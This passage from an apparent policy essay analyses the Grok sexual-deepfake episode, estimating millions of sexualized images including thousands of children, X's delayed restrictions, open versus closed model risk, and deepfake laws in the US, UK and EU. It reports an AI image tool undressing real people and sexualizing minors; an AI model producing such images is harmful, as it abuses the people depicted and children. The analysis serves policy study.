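With a sample this large, the sampling error in the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 either way, so any serious error would have to come from how the software classified the pictures. CCDH's estimate for children, about 23,000, is less certain because it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000.

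These are also counts of sexualized pictures, not crimes. A picture of an adult in a bikini may show an invented person, or someone who asked for the picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images, but the sample cannot establish a minimum, and a sexualized image of a child does not meet the legal definition of CSAM in every country. Even if most of the 3 million pictures were lawful, the rest would be an enormous amount of abuse in less than two weeks. The New York Times found that the number of images produced in that time exceeded the collections of sexualized deepfakes on other websites.

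X at first put the responsibility on users, saying in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Stability AI had also told users that they were responsible for what they made, but it had no control over the copies of its model on their computers, while X could have changed Grok at any time.

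It limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14, 16 days after the launch. Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform.

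The episode shows that closed release does not guarantee safety. OpenAI had used its control over DALL-E 2 to limit misuse, but X launched a feature that undressed people in images and restricted it only after an international outcry.

The two kinds of release are not equally risky. When X added restrictions, they applied to everyone who used Grok there, including people who didn't want them. Regulators also knew which company to investigate. Neither is true of a model on thousands of private computers. Grok's output was probably easier to count than any open model's because Grok posted it publicly. Nobody can take a random sample of what people make at home with Stable Diffusion, so it isn't possible to say which has produced more abuse.

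Grok also makes marginal risk harder to use, because a badly run closed service makes open models look better by comparison. Suppose older tools produce 10,000 abusive pictures a month and a new open model raises the total to 50,000. Its marginal harm is 40,000 pictures. If a careless closed service had already brought the total to 100,000, the same open model might raise it only to 110,000, because most people would stay with the easier tool. Its marginal harm would then be 10,000 pictures, even though the model is no safer. If a regulator later fixes the closed service, many of its users may switch to the open model. Analysts therefore need to state which closed service they are comparing with and how well its safeguards work.

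### Laws on images, hosts and tools

A law against sexual deepfakes can target the person who makes or shares an image, the site that hosts it, the tool used to make it, or the developer of the underlying model. Most of the new rules do not cover developers of general-purpose models.

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, targets images and hosts. It immediately became a federal crime to knowingly publish NCII or threaten to do so, and the law covers AI-generated pictures of an identifiable person that look authentic. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps built around users' posts have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which began four months after the worst of the Grok episode.

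The act doesn't cover someone who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it private. It also doesn't require a site to take down a likeness adapter, even one whose only purpose is to make such pictures, because the adapter itself is not a picture. The victim has to find the material before asking for its removal, as under Civitai's early rules.

Britain also puts duties on hosts. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. On September 9, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It was still issuing updates on the Grok investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

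The British government has also proposed banning image generators made or adapted to produce CSAM. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, possess or supply one, with up to five years in prison. The bill was before the House of Lords in January 2026. The wording could apply to a LoRA adapter trained on abuse images, so police would not have to find any generated images. It would not apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5 as Runway released it, because nobody made that model to produce CSAM.

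Much would depend on how the offence applied to models that fall between general-purpose generators and specialized CSAM tools, such as versions of Stable Diffusion retrained on adult pornography. Someone who published such a model for lawful use has not adapted it to produce CSAM, even if offenders prefer it. The offence therefore seems best suited to specialized tools and the people who trade them.

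In November 2025 the government added a provision that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether a model can produce CSAM. Authorized testers could directly measure how well a data filter or an erasure method works, including after fine-tuning, without using a stand-in like the glasses in Creţu's experiment. As announced, the provision permits these tests but does not require developers to run them. Developers of open models can act on the results only before publishing the weights.

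The European Union has acted against hosts and tools. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission has been investigating Grok under the Act, and Vergnolle sees the case as a test of whether regulators can enforce existing rules. The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026.

How much the ban affects open models depends on which tools it covers. Apps sold for undressing people are the obvious target, and their operators are businesses that a regulator can pursue. But AI Forensics found that general image editors on Hugging Face can do the same thing. If the ban covers these editors too, a site hosting them could add a filter or take them down, but people who have already downloaded the models could keep using them.
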